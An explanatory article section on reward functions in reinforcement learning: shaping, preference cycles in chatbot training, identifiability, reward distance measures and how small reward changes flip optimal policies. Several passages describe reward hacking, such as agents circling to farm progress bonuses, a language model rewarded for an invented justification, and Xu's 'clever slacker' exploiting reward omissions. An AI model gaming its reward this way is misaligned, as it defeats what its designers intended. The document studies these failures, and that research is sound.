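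Designers have practical reasons to set modal tasks. A simulator may underestimate how easily a robot slips from a risky place into a dangerous one, so a robot that learns to avoid risky places may be safer in the real world. Skalse and Abate sketch, but have not tested, a learning method in which the agent separately estimates how well it could get back to the start from each state, and the main reward shrinks as that estimate falls.

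*The Reward Hypothesis is False*, a 2022 abstract, reports the same results on multiple objectives, risk and modal tasks, and concludes that they disprove Sutton's claim. That conclusion is too strong, because the proofs keep the state fixed, as with the XOR task. Goals that violate independence or continuity are stronger counterexamples, because on the strict reading no reward function can encode them, even if the state is enlarged.

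### One number or several

Silver and his co-authors wrote in "Reward is enough" that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. In "Scalar reward is not enough", Vamplew and colleagues object that weighted combinations can never favour some of the best available compromises and can't represent strict priorities. They add that a single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so methods for lists are more general.

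Their other arguments are about learning and biology. An agent that receives a separate reward for each objective can learn about all of them at once and adapt quickly when their importance changes, while an agent that receives only the total has to start learning again. They also argue that animals have many drives that no single signal could combine. For example, pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days.

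The usual reply is that any final choice implies a trade-off. A robot can't be upstairs and downstairs at once, so whatever it does prioritizes one floor's cans over the other's. A list of rewards doesn't determine what the robot should do until somebody adds a rule for combining them, and the designer could have built that rule into the reward.

This reply is right that no agent can avoid trade-offs, but it doesn't show that a fixed exchange rate can describe them. The owner who chooses (4, 4) has made a trade-off that no non-negative weights can reproduce. A single reward can then match the owner's choices only with extra memory, or not at all if those choices violate the axioms.

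The existence of separate biological drives doesn't prove that a single reward couldn't describe an animal's behaviour. Ávila Pires and colleagues discuss a model by Keramati and Gutkin in which an animal has several internal needs, each with an ideal level, and its reward is the reduction in its overall distance from those levels. Food gives a large reward when the animal is hungry and little when it is full, so a single reward can account for several needs if the state includes the animal's internal condition.

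Separate objectives do have a practical advantage, because people are bad at choosing how much of one objective to trade for another. Ávila Pires and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Knox and others of published reward functions for self-driving cars. Even the most cautious of these functions would rate as acceptable a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the reviewers' estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. Nobody would have accepted that trade-off if it had been stated in terms of crashes and journeys.

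### Values without a common scale

Some people would refuse to name any exchange rate. In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang to distinguish two problems. Two values are incomparable if neither is better and they aren't equally good, as some philosophers say of happiness and justice. They are incommensurable if they have no common unit, as with a walk on the beach and a breakfast. Chang points out that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass.

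A standard test in philosophy distinguishes incomparability from indifference. Suppose somebody has no preference between a career in law and one in music. If the two were equally good, a slightly higher salary in law would make them prefer law. If they still have no preference with the higher salary, the careers weren't equally good.

A reward function can't represent two careers that remain incomparable after one of them improves. If both are worth 50, any improvement to one ranks it above the other. Abel and colleagues conclude that anyone who writes down a reward must reject both incomparability and incommensurability. Completeness alone excludes incomparability but not incommensurability, because a person can rank a walk above a breakfast without measuring either. Turning the ranking into a common scale requires the other axioms, particularly continuity.

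The reply about final choices applies here too, since the person eventually takes one of the jobs. But choosing law doesn't show that law was better, and the same person could have chosen music without making a mistake. Several reward functions can represent this if one policy ranks above another only when it ranks higher under all of them. Some pairs of policies are then left unranked, as the two jobs are for the person, and the agent needs another rule to choose between them.

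### Groups that prefer in circles

A group can have circular preferences even if none of its members do. Suppose three people rank three answers from a chatbot from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle, and it violates transitivity.

Cycles matter because developers often train chatbots on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer x a score r(x) and predicts that people prefer x to y with probability

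1/(1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

To match the three people's preferences, the model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible. Its best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Liu and others that the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of annotators grows. This probability doesn't measure how much the cycles matter, since a cycle among three poor answers would do little harm.

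According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), fitting scores anyway behaves like the Borda rule, which ranks options by their average success against all the others, and near-copies of an answer can change the result. If we add an answer C′ that means the same as C, and people split evenly between the two, B's average success rate rises to 56%, while C and C′ have 50% and A has 44%. B now wins because the method counts its success against C twice.

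*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes replacing the score for each answer with a preference model, which takes two answers and estimates the probability that people prefer one to the other. Because it compares pairs, the model can represent cycles. Training becomes a game between two policies, each trained to produce answers that people prefer to the other's. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, which here means a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. For the three people, the equilibrium policy gives A, B and C with equal probability. Adding C′ only splits C's one-third probability between the two copies.

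Later work makes such equilibria easier to reach. Most methods penalise the chatbot for moving too far from its starting point, which shifts the equilibrium they find. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that a method without this penalty converges to the original equilibrium if some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, identify a lack of exploration as a major obstacle. Their method explores deliberately. In tests with the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it beat the score-based and Nash methods they compared it with on several benchmarks.

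*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) fits scores to data that include cycles, and the resulting rankings violate two fairness conditions less often than those of a standard linear Bradley–Terry model. Any such ranking must still contradict the majority on at least one comparison in each cycle.

In Nash training, each policy still maximises an expected value, the probability that people prefer its answer to its rival's. But no answer has a fixed reward. Answer A's reward is ⅔ against B and ⅓ against C, so it changes as the rival learns.

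## Different reward functions with the same optimal behaviour

If one reward function can express a goal, others always can too. Scaling the rewards, as with the can-collecting robot's doubled rewards, keeps the same policies optimal, and so do some less obvious changes. Abel and Herrmann point out that every policy is optimal if the reward is always zero, so a zero reward fits any behaviour. We can therefore never tell from optimal behaviour alone exactly which reward an agent is maximising.

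### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a large family of changes that never affect which policies are optimal. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step from s to the next state s′:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. The potentials can be any numbers, except that a state in which the task has ended must have a potential of 0.

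To see why it works, add up the extra rewards along a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens with every later potential. After T steps, only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. The first term shrinks towards zero in an endless run and equals zero once the task has ended. The return of every run that starts in s₀ therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

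Take a chain of three states, A, B and a goal that ends the task, with γ = 0.9. The agent can go forward or back, and going back from A leaves it in A. The step from B to the goal earns 10, and all other steps earn 0. Now give A a potential of 5 and B a potential of 8. The new rewards are:

- from A to B: 0 + 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2
- from B to the goal: 10 + 0 − 8 = 2
- from B back to A: 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 8 = −3.5
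- staying in A: 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5

| Policy, starting from A | Original return | Shaped rewards | Shaped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| go straight to the goal | 9 | 2.2, 2 | 4 |
| go back and forth between A and B | 0 | 2.2, −3.5, 2.2, −3.5, … | −5 |
| stay in A | 0 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, … | −5 |

Every return from A falls by 5. From B, every return falls by 8.

Designers use shaping to speed up learning. If the potentials equal the optimal values, 9 for A and 10 for B, each step forward earns 0 and any other step earns less, so the agent can find the best action by looking only at the next reward. A designer who knew the optimal values would not need to train the agent, but a rough estimate of them may still help. In a grid where each step earned −1 and an attempted move succeeded 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues estimated the value of each square as minus its distance to the goal divided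 by 0.8, and used that estimate as the potential.

In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that an agent that starts with Q-values based on the potentials makes the same updates as one that receives shaping rewards. Shaping thus acts as an initial estimate of the values of states and does not change the goal.

This can repair the bonus for capturing a queen in chess. Suppose the designer makes the potential depend on the balance of pieces, with a queen worth 0.5, and doesn't discount rewards. Capturing the opponent's queen then adds 0.5 to the reward, losing one's own subtracts 0.5, and the end of the game cancels any remaining advantage. The bonuses add up to zero in every game, so a program can't gain from them by collecting pieces and losing.

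### Changes that only look harmless

Ng and colleagues also prove that if an added reward term doesn't have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), it changes the optimal policy in some environments.

Adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't change which policy is optimal in a task that never ends. With γ = 0.9, an extra 2 per step adds 20 to every policy's return. But the constant can change the optimal policy in a task that can end. Suppose a robot in a maze gets a reward of −1 per step, and the quickest way out takes five steps. Leaving by that route has a return of −4.10, and never leaving has a return of −10. Adding 2 makes the reward +1 per step, which changes these returns to 4.10 and 10, so the best policy is to stay in the maze forever.

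Shaping can also add 2 to each step inside the maze. A potential of −20 in every square does this, because 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2. The potential outside has to be 0, though, so the step through the exit gains 20 instead of 2. Leaving in five steps is then worth 15.90 and staying is worth 10, which is the same difference as in the original maze. Adding only the constant leaves out the larger reward at the exit, so it rewards the robot for the time it spends inside.

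A bonus for progress can also go wrong if there is no matching penalty for going back. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

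Klassen (2016) gives a simpler version in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the work of Ng and colleagues. Each step earns −1, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. A bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal raises the reward for a step forward to 2, while a step back still earns −1. A step forward and back therefore earns 1, and an agent that repeats it forever can collect more than any trip to the goal would earn. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward, the agent also loses 3 for each step back. The round trip then earns −2, as it did without the bonus.

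OpenAI reports that an agent in a racing game also went round in circles, and suggests that very little human feedback might have prevented this. Whether it would have depends on how people give feedback. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* describes two experiments in which people trained learners in a virtual animal-training task. A model in which a reward is a comment on the action just taken fitted their feedback better than one in which the learner tries to collect as much reward as possible. Ho, Cushman and colleagues compare the same two explanations in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*. A teacher who praises every correct step, and means only "that was right", has created a progress bonus. An agent that tries to maximise its total praise may do best by undoing its progress and earning the praise again.

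### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Anyone trying to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour has to deal with these equivalent rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) determines how much of the reward stays unknown even with unlimited data. "Partial identifiability" means that the data narrow the reward down to a set of candidates but not to a single one.

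Their results include a change called redistribution, which is possible when the reward depends on the next state as well as the state and action. When an action has several possible results, redistribution changes their rewards but keeps the average the same. It also allows any change to the rewards for steps that can't happen.

| Unlimited data about | What stays unknown |
|---|---|
| which actions are optimal in each state | any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
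| how often an imperfect agent takes each action | shaping and redistribution |
| noisy human comparisons of parts of runs | only the rewards for impossible steps |

The imperfect agent in the second row chooses better actions more often, according to a known formula. Its mistakes are informative because larger ones are rarer. For the same reason, noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones. If a person always picks the better of two runs, an observer learns only the order. Returns of 10, 9 and 0 put three runs in the same order as returns of 10, 1 and 0, but the middle run is better than a coin toss between the other two, which returns 5 on average, only in the first case. If the person makes fewer mistakes when the difference in return is larger, the error rate shows how large each difference is. This relies on people's mistakes following the assumed formula, and Skalse and colleagues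 consider it unlikely that such assumptions hold perfectly.

Much of this ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same, because a designer who wants only an optimal policy can use any reward with the right optimal actions. When the environment changes, most kinds of ambiguity other than scaling and shaping can do great damage. Scaling and shaping remain harmless as long as the discount factor stays the same, because the cancelling argument doesn't depend on the transition probabilities.

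*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the agent has learned a reward that ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent goes to A, as the user wants. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the user's last choice.

Redistributing reward across an action's possible outcomes can be just as misleading. When the can-collecting robot searches on a low battery in its original office, it is equally likely to succeed, which earns 1.9, or run flat, which earns −3. Swapping the two numbers would make the robot lose 3 for a successful search and gain 1.9 for running flat. The average would still be −0.55 and every Q-value would be unchanged, so nobody could tell the two reward functions apart by watching the robot in that office.

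Suppose the robot moves to an office where searching on a low battery drains the battery completely nine times in ten. With the original reward, searching once on a low battery and then returning to the old policy is worth 6.4, compared with 9 for docking, so the robot docks. With the swapped reward, searching is worth 10.32, so the robot searches.

Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the data can't rule out redistribution, then wherever the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, the learned reward's average for each action could be any number. The proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state. If a reward depends only on the current state and action, there is nothing to redistribute. Restricting rewards to that form helps only if the goal fits it, and the goal of an owner who cares about flat batteries doesn't, because it depends on the state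 that an action leads to.

More data from the original office wouldn't help, but watching the robot in both offices would distinguish the two rewards. Abel and Herrmann list this kind of intervention as one remedy. Another is to prefer certain kinds of rewards, such as simple ones, but the simplest reward isn't guaranteed to be the right one.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

The numerical difference between a learned reward function and the intended one is a poor measure of how closely they match. The rewards R and 1,000 × R have very different values but rank all policies identically. The values of 0.001 × R and −0.001 × R are almost equal, yet the best policy for one is the worst for the other. Even without a reversed sign, a tiny difference can change which policy is optimal.

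The designer could instead train an agent on the learned reward and see how well it performs. Gleave and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation, that a bad result may be caused by the training rather than the reward, and that a good result applies only to the test environment. They propose a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which removes the irrelevant differences between two reward functions before comparing them.

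EPIC takes the reward for a step from s to s′, subtracts the average reward for leaving s, and adds γ times the average reward for leaving s′. A potential of 5 in s lowers every reward for leaving s by 5, so it lowers their average by 5 too, and the subtraction removes it. The term for s′ removes the effect of the potential there in the same way. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of steps. Correlation ignores scale and constants. The distance is

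√((1 − ρ)/2)

which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites. Ignoring constants is safe here because Gleave and colleagues assume endless, discounted tasks. In the maze, a comparison that sampled only the steps before the exit could miss the difference between hurrying and never leaving.

In one of their grids, two rewards have the same optimal policy as long as every move succeeds, but the EPIC distance between them is 0.27. If the agent can slip, the optimal policies differ, because under one of the rewards it is better to take a route with a penalty of 1 than to risk a cliff with a penalty of 4.

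They also learned four rewards for a maze and trained new agents on them after moving a wall. Two of the rewards had EPIC distances below 0.07 from the true one, and agents trained on them scored −6.30 and −5.04, compared with −6.59 for an agent trained on the true reward. The other two had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and their agents scored −22.7 and −29.0.

The EPIC distance between two reward functions depends on which steps are sampled. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward that matched the true one except near a single out-of-the-way spot, where it was higher than at the real goal. The distance between the two rewards was only 0.00005 when the steps came from an expert's routes, but 0.397 when they came from a mixture of expert and random movement. An agent trained on the designed reward did about as badly as the worst of the agents trained on other rewards.

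*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a wide sample makes EPIC evaluate learned rewards on steps unlike any in their training data, where their values may be inaccurate. It proposes a distance, DARD, that takes the environment's transitions into account. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses how to compare rewards when transitions are sparse, and still requires that shaping not affect the comparison. Most researchers have used EPIC to evaluate rewards after training, but *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) uses it during training, as part of the objective.

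Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) criticise EPIC's guarantee in *STARC*. The guarantee limits how much return an agent can lose by following the wrong reward, but the limit grows with the size of the rewards. Rewards can be huge even when the best and worst policies have nearly the same return, so a loss that is small relative to the rewards may be the entire difference in return between those policies.

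STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that remove redistribution as well as shaping and scale. One version picks any fixed policy, works out the value V of each state under it, and replaces the reward for each action with the average of

R − V(s) + γV(s′)

In the three-state chain, the policy of always going back has a value of 0 in both A and B under the original reward, and −5 in A and −8 in B under the shaped one. Adjusting the shaped rewards with these values gives 2.2 + 5 − 7.2 = 0 for going from A to B and 2 + 8 = 10 for reaching the goal from B, which are the original rewards. Averaging over the next state removes differences due to redistribution. The last steps are to divide each adjusted reward by its overall size and measure the distance between the results.

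A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, so it matches the strict reading of "well thought of". Skalse and colleagues also prove upper and lower bounds on the most true return that an agent could lose by switching to a policy that the other reward ranks at least as high. This loss is measured as a share of the gap in true return between the best and worst policies, and each bound is a fixed multiple of the distance.

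In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and lost return was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. Estimates in larger environments are less reliable. In a simulated robot-arm task, a reward and its shaped copy had an estimated distance of 0.90, although the true distance was 0. The estimates still ranked the test rewards in the expected order.

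STARC is precise because it uses the transition probabilities of one environment. In the original office, it gives the can-collecting robot's reward and the swapped version a distance of zero, though one of them would lead the robot to drain its battery in the third office. EPIC doesn't use the transition probabilities, so it gives the two a nonzero distance. Skalse and colleagues recommend computing STARC with the transitions of the environment where the agent will work, but a designer can do this only if they can sample from that environment.

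## How a small change in reward can change the optimal policy

Changing a reward by a thousandth can replace the optimal policy with a completely different one, even though potential-based shaping can change every number in a reward function without changing which policies are optimal. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) uses this sensitivity to small changes to explain why language models trained by reinforcement learning can behave erratically. The paper breaks the reward-policy map, which takes a reward function to an optimal policy for it, into steps. The reward function determines the Q-values, the Q-values determine the best actions in each state, and the policy picks from among those actions.

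### Q-values move only a little

Suppose that no reward changes by more than ε. Under any fixed policy, the first reward of a run then changes by at most ε, the discounted second reward by at most γε, and so on. The return changes by at most

ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ)

A Q-value is the highest return available after a given action, so it can't change by more than that either. Xu derives the same limit from the Bellman equation.

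In an endless task, adding the same constant to every reward changes the Q-values as much as a reward change of that size can. With a discount factor of 0.99, an extra 0.1 per step raises every Q-value by 10. If some rewards rise and others fall, the effects partly cancel and the Q-values change less.

### The jump at a tie

Suppose an agent makes a single choice between left and right, and then the task ends. Left earns a reward of 1.001 and right earns 1.000, so the only optimal policy is to go left. Swapping the two rewards changes each reward and Q-value by only 0.001, but it makes going right the only optimal policy.

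Swapping rewards of 1.000001 and 1.000000 would have had the same effect. An arbitrarily small change in reward can therefore switch the optimal policy completely, which means the map from rewards to optimal policies is discontinuous at a tie.

Choosing at random between tied actions doesn't remove the jump. If left and right both earn 1.000, the agent takes each with probability 0.5. Any increase in the reward for right raises the probability of going right to 1. Xu measures the jump by total variation distance, which in a single state is the amount of probability that would have to move between actions to turn one policy into the other. The jump is 0.5 with two tied actions and 0.9 with ten.

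In a longer task, changing one reward also changes the Q-values of earlier states, so it is less obvious that a small change can always break a tie. Xu proves that it can by working backwards. Start with the old Q-values and raise one of the tied actions by a small amount. Then find rewards that produce these new Q-values by rearranging the Bellman equation:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (the expected value of the best Q-value in the next state)

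Raising one Q-value by some amount requires changing each reward by at most (1 + γ) times that amount, which is less than double. An arbitrarily small change in reward can therefore break any tie in favour of any of the tied actions.

### The safe zone around a clear choice

The action gap in a state is the difference in Q-value between the best and the second-best action. Call it δ. If rewards change by at most ε, the best action's Q-value can fall by ε/(1 − γ) and the second-best action's can rise by the same amount. The best action stays best as long as these two movements together are smaller than δ, which means

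ε < (1 − γ)δ/2

If the discount factor is 0.99 and the best action in every state has a value at least 0.5 higher than the next best, changing each reward by less than 0.01 × 0.5/2 = 0.0025 doesn't alter the optimal policy.

This limit is exact when a choice has permanent consequences. Suppose an agent chooses once between two loops and stays in the chosen one forever. The left loop earns 1.005 per step and the right loop earns 1.000, so with γ = 0.99 the loops are worth 100.5 and 100. Lowering the left reward by 0.0025 and raising the right reward by the same amount makes both loops worth 100.25.

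The limit is stricter than necessary when an action's effects soon fade. With γ = 0.9, the can-collecting robot has a gap of 1 in both states, which gives a safe zone of 0.05. But no other policy ties with the optimal one until the average reward for some action in some state changes by at least 0.5. The robot soon returns to the same two states whatever it does, so changes to later rewards affect both of its options in much the same way.

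Zhang, Imani and Lan (2026), in *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates*, study environments whose rewards and transition probabilities drift over time. They define a global action gap, which is the smallest action gap in any state, and prove that the optimal policy stays fixed under small enough drift whenever this gap exceeds a set margin. In a very large problem, the state with the smallest gap may be irrelevant to the task, so they allow the gap to be calculated over only the relevant states, such as those the agent visits.

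Some problems always have a state where two actions are tied for best. Pokou (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, describes an optimal policy as a map that divides the states into regions, each with its own best action. For example, a shop might reorder when its stock is below a certain level and wait when it is above. If stock can take any value and the Q-values vary smoothly with it, reordering and waiting are equally good exactly at that level. A small change in the reward will usually move the level slightly, so the shop acts differently only when its stock is close to it.

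A designer can't protect against a wrong reward by artificially widening the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second best. *Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) presents ways of computing Q-values that widen this gap without changing which action is best. Agents that chose actions from approximate values performed much better with these methods, because an estimation error was less likely to reverse the order of two actions. But the methods preserve whichever action is best under the given reward, so a change in reward that makes another action best still changes the policy.

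### A grid in which the route depends on the cost of a step

*Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, has a well-known example of these jumps. A robot moves around a grid four squares wide and three high, with a wall in the second square of the middle row. The top-right square is an exit worth +1, and the square below it is an exit worth −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. There is no discounting, and the robot receives the same small reward for every step, usually −0.04.

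Changing only the reward per step gives different optimal policies:

| Reward per step | Optimal behaviour |
|---|---|
| below −1.6284 | head for the nearest exit, even the one worth −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | take the shortest route to +1, at the risk of slipping into −1 |
| −0.04 | take the long way round from the third square of the bottom row |
| −0.0221 to 0 | take no risk, even if that means walking into a wall repeatedly |
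| above 0 | never leave |

Russell and Norvig mention further optimal policies for other ranges. Within each range, the policy stays the same. For example, the penalty for each step can rise fivefold, from 0.0850 to 0.4278, without changing the optimal action in any square.

Near a threshold where the optimal policy changes, two moves have almost the same value. From the third square of the bottom row, the robot can take the shortcut up past the −1 exit or go left, the long way round the wall. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021), a set of lecture notes on the same grid, gives the value of each move when a step earns −0.04. Going left is worth 0.6511 and going up 0.6323, so the action gap is only 0.0188.

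The return of a fixed policy is a straight-line function of the reward per step, r, because it equals the average exit reward plus r times the average number of steps. Solving the equations for this square gives:

- long way round: 0.948 + 8.42r
- shortcut: 0.756 + 4.13r

The two lines cross at r = −0.0448, so the long way is optimal at −0.044 and the shortcut is optimal at −0.046. Switching to the shortcut reduces the robot's average number of steps from 8.4 to 4.1 but raises its chance of ending up in the −1 exit from 2.6% to 12.2%.

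A robot that starts in the bottom-left corner, as in the textbook, would behave identically at both values, because its optimal route goes up the left-hand side and no slip takes it to the square where the policy changes. This is why Zhang and colleagues allow the gap to cover only the states that matter.

Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024) describe a similar pattern more generally in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*. They train agents that receive a description of the current reward and adapt to it without further training. This works only if similar rewards usually have similar optimal policies. They report that small changes in reward sometimes switch the optimal policy abruptly, but that these switches are sparse. One could contrive a problem in which the switches aren't sparse, but the researchers did not come across one in practice.

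### What a jump can cost

Suppose each step in the grid should earn −0.044, but the designer writes −0.046. From the third square of the bottom row, the robot then takes the shortcut when it should go the long way round. This more than quadruples its risk of ending in the wrong exit, but lowers its expected return under the intended reward by only about 0.004, from 0.578 to 0.574.

The loss is small because a slight change in reward can only reverse the order of policies that were nearly equal. For discounted tasks, a short argument turns this into a general limit on regret, the expected return that a policy loses compared with the best one. Let R be the old reward and R′ the new one, with no reward changed by more than ε, and let π and π′ be optimal policies for R and R′. Then:

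- Under R, the return of π′ is at most ε/(1 − γ) lower than it is under R′.
- Under R′, the return of π′ is at least as high as that of π.
- Under R′, the return of π is at most ε/(1 − γ) lower than it is under R.

Putting these together, the new policy's regret under the old reward is at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, no return can exceed 100. If every reward is also correct to within 0.01, the new policy loses at most 2. The loss can be this large in the two-loop example. If the correct rewards are 0.51 per step for the left loop and 0.49 for the right, an error of 0.01 in each can make both 0.50. An agent that then chooses the right loop gets a return of 49 instead of 51.

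*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) quotes a much weaker guarantee from Singh and Yee (1994). If Q-values are wrong by at most e, an agent that always picks the action with the highest Q-value loses at most 2e/(1 − γ). A reward error of 0.01 can move the Q-values by 1, and the theorem then allows a loss of 200, twice the highest possible return. The direct argument gives a tighter bound because the wrong Q-values all come from a single slightly wrong reward function. Arbitrary Q-value errors of the same size could lead the agent to choose a worse action at every step.

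*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) describes the same trade-off in terms of the action gap, the difference in value between two actions. As the gap grows, an agent working from estimated values is less likely to confuse the actions, but it loses more value if it does.

### When the reward leaves something out

This reassurance depends on measuring the loss with a reward that includes everything the designer cares about. Suppose a language model answers a mathematics question, and the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The designer also values sound reasoning at 0.5, but the reward doesn't include it. A correct answer with sound reasoning therefore gets the same reward as a correct answer followed by an invented justification.

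Now the designer adds a bonus of 0.001 for brevity. The answer with the invented justification happens to be shorter, so it becomes the only optimal answer. Nothing is lost under the written reward, but by the designer's own standards the model has gained 0.001 for brevity and lost 0.5 for its reasoning.

The regret bound still holds, but ε must be the difference between the written reward and the intended one, which is 0.5, not 0.001. The size of the last edit to a reward function is therefore a poor guide to how much harm that edit can do.

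Xu proves a general version. Suppose the intended reward is the training reward plus a missing part, and a policy is optimal for the training reward. If, in some state the policy reaches, another action is just as good as the policy's choice under the training reward and better on the missing part, then the policy is not optimal for the intended reward. Xu calls a model that exploits such an omission a "clever slacker", such as one that gives a correct answer but ignores the format the user asked for.

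Rewards of only 0 or 1 make such ties common. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, and there is no discounting, every next token from which the model could still reach a correct answer has a Q-value of 1. Xu argues that under such rewards, whatever breaks the ties determines which of a huge number of equally good answers the model gives.

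A designer can also break ties on purpose. A small bonus for the requested format, or a small penalty for length, can make the preferred answer the only optimal one without making a wrong answer worthwhile. This works only for preferences the designer remembers to include.

### When the error is small only on average

The bound also requires every reward to be nearly right, but people who learn a reward function from data usually measure its average error. Suppose there are 1,000 states with true rewards between 0 and 1. A learned reward function is correct in 999 of them, but in the remaining state it gives 10 when the true reward is 0. Its average error is 10/1,000 = 0.01, the same as the harmless error in the earlier example.

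If an agent can reach the faulty state and stay there, then with γ = 0.99 doing so is worth about 10/0.01 = 1,000 under the learned reward, while staying in any other state is worth at most 100. The optimal policy for the learned reward therefore goes to the faulty state, where it earns none of the reward the designer intended. This policy can lose almost all of the possible 100, compared with at most 2 when the error was below 0.01 everywhere.

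Optimisation makes this outcome more likely than one would expect from the average. A randomly chosen state has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the faulty one, but an agent that looks for the highest reward will seek it out. An error of the opposite sign would matter less, because the agent would avoid an unimportant state whose learned reward was 10 too low.

An average can still give a valid bound if it uses the right weights. The argument for the 2ε/(1 − γ) limit compares the true and learned rewards only along the runs of the two policies that are optimal for them. It still holds if ε is replaced by the average error in the states each policy visits, with later visits discounted. In the example, the agent spends nearly all its time in the faulty state, so the average error along its runs is close to 10. But a designer doesn't know where the new policy will go until that policy exists.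 That is why the change that Gleave and colleagues made to a reward near one out-of-the-way spot did not show up along an expert's routes.

McKinney, Duan and colleagues, in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found a related problem in rewards learned from people's preferences. Researchers usually judge such a reward by the performance of the agent that trained alongside it. McKinney and colleagues instead used the finished reward to train new agents from scratch, in small grid-like problems and continuous control tasks. Some rewards that had worked for the original agent did not work for the new ones. How badly they failed could depend on the design of the reward model and on which runs were in its training data. A new agent behaves differently from the old one at first, so it may visit states in which nobody has checked the reward. McKinney and colleagues recommend retraining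 as a regular test of learned rewards.

### Smoothing the jump

The bonus for randomness in entropy regularisation removes the discontinuity. Its strength is a number α, known as the temperature. The optimal policy then gives every action some probability, in proportion to

e^(Q(s, a)/α)

where the Q-values include future bonuses. Equal Q-values get equal probabilities, and nearly equal Q-values get nearly equal ones.

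In the task with rewards of 1.001 for left and 1.000 for right, an agent with α = 0.1 goes left 50.25% of the time. Swapping the rewards reduces this to 49.75%, a shift of half a percentage point instead of a complete switch.

Xu proves that if rewards change by at most ε, the total variation distance between the old and new policies in any state is at most

ε/(2α(1 − γ))

For the single choice, γ is 0 and the limit is 0.001/0.2 = 0.005, almost exactly the shift that occurs.

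This guarantee becomes very weak over long horizons. With ε = 0.01, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 5, which rules nothing out because total variation distance can never exceed 1. The limit is informative only when ε is below 2α(1 − γ), which is 0.002 here and would be 0.0002 with γ = 0.999.

The weakness is real, not just the result of a loose proof. Suppose both loops earn 0.50 per step, so the agent picks each half the time. If the left reward rises to 0.51 and the right one falls to 0.49, the loops are worth 51 and 49 over the long run. With α = 0.1, the odds in favour of the left loop become e^20, or about 485 million to one. The policy varies continuously with the reward, but so steeply that in practice it jumps.

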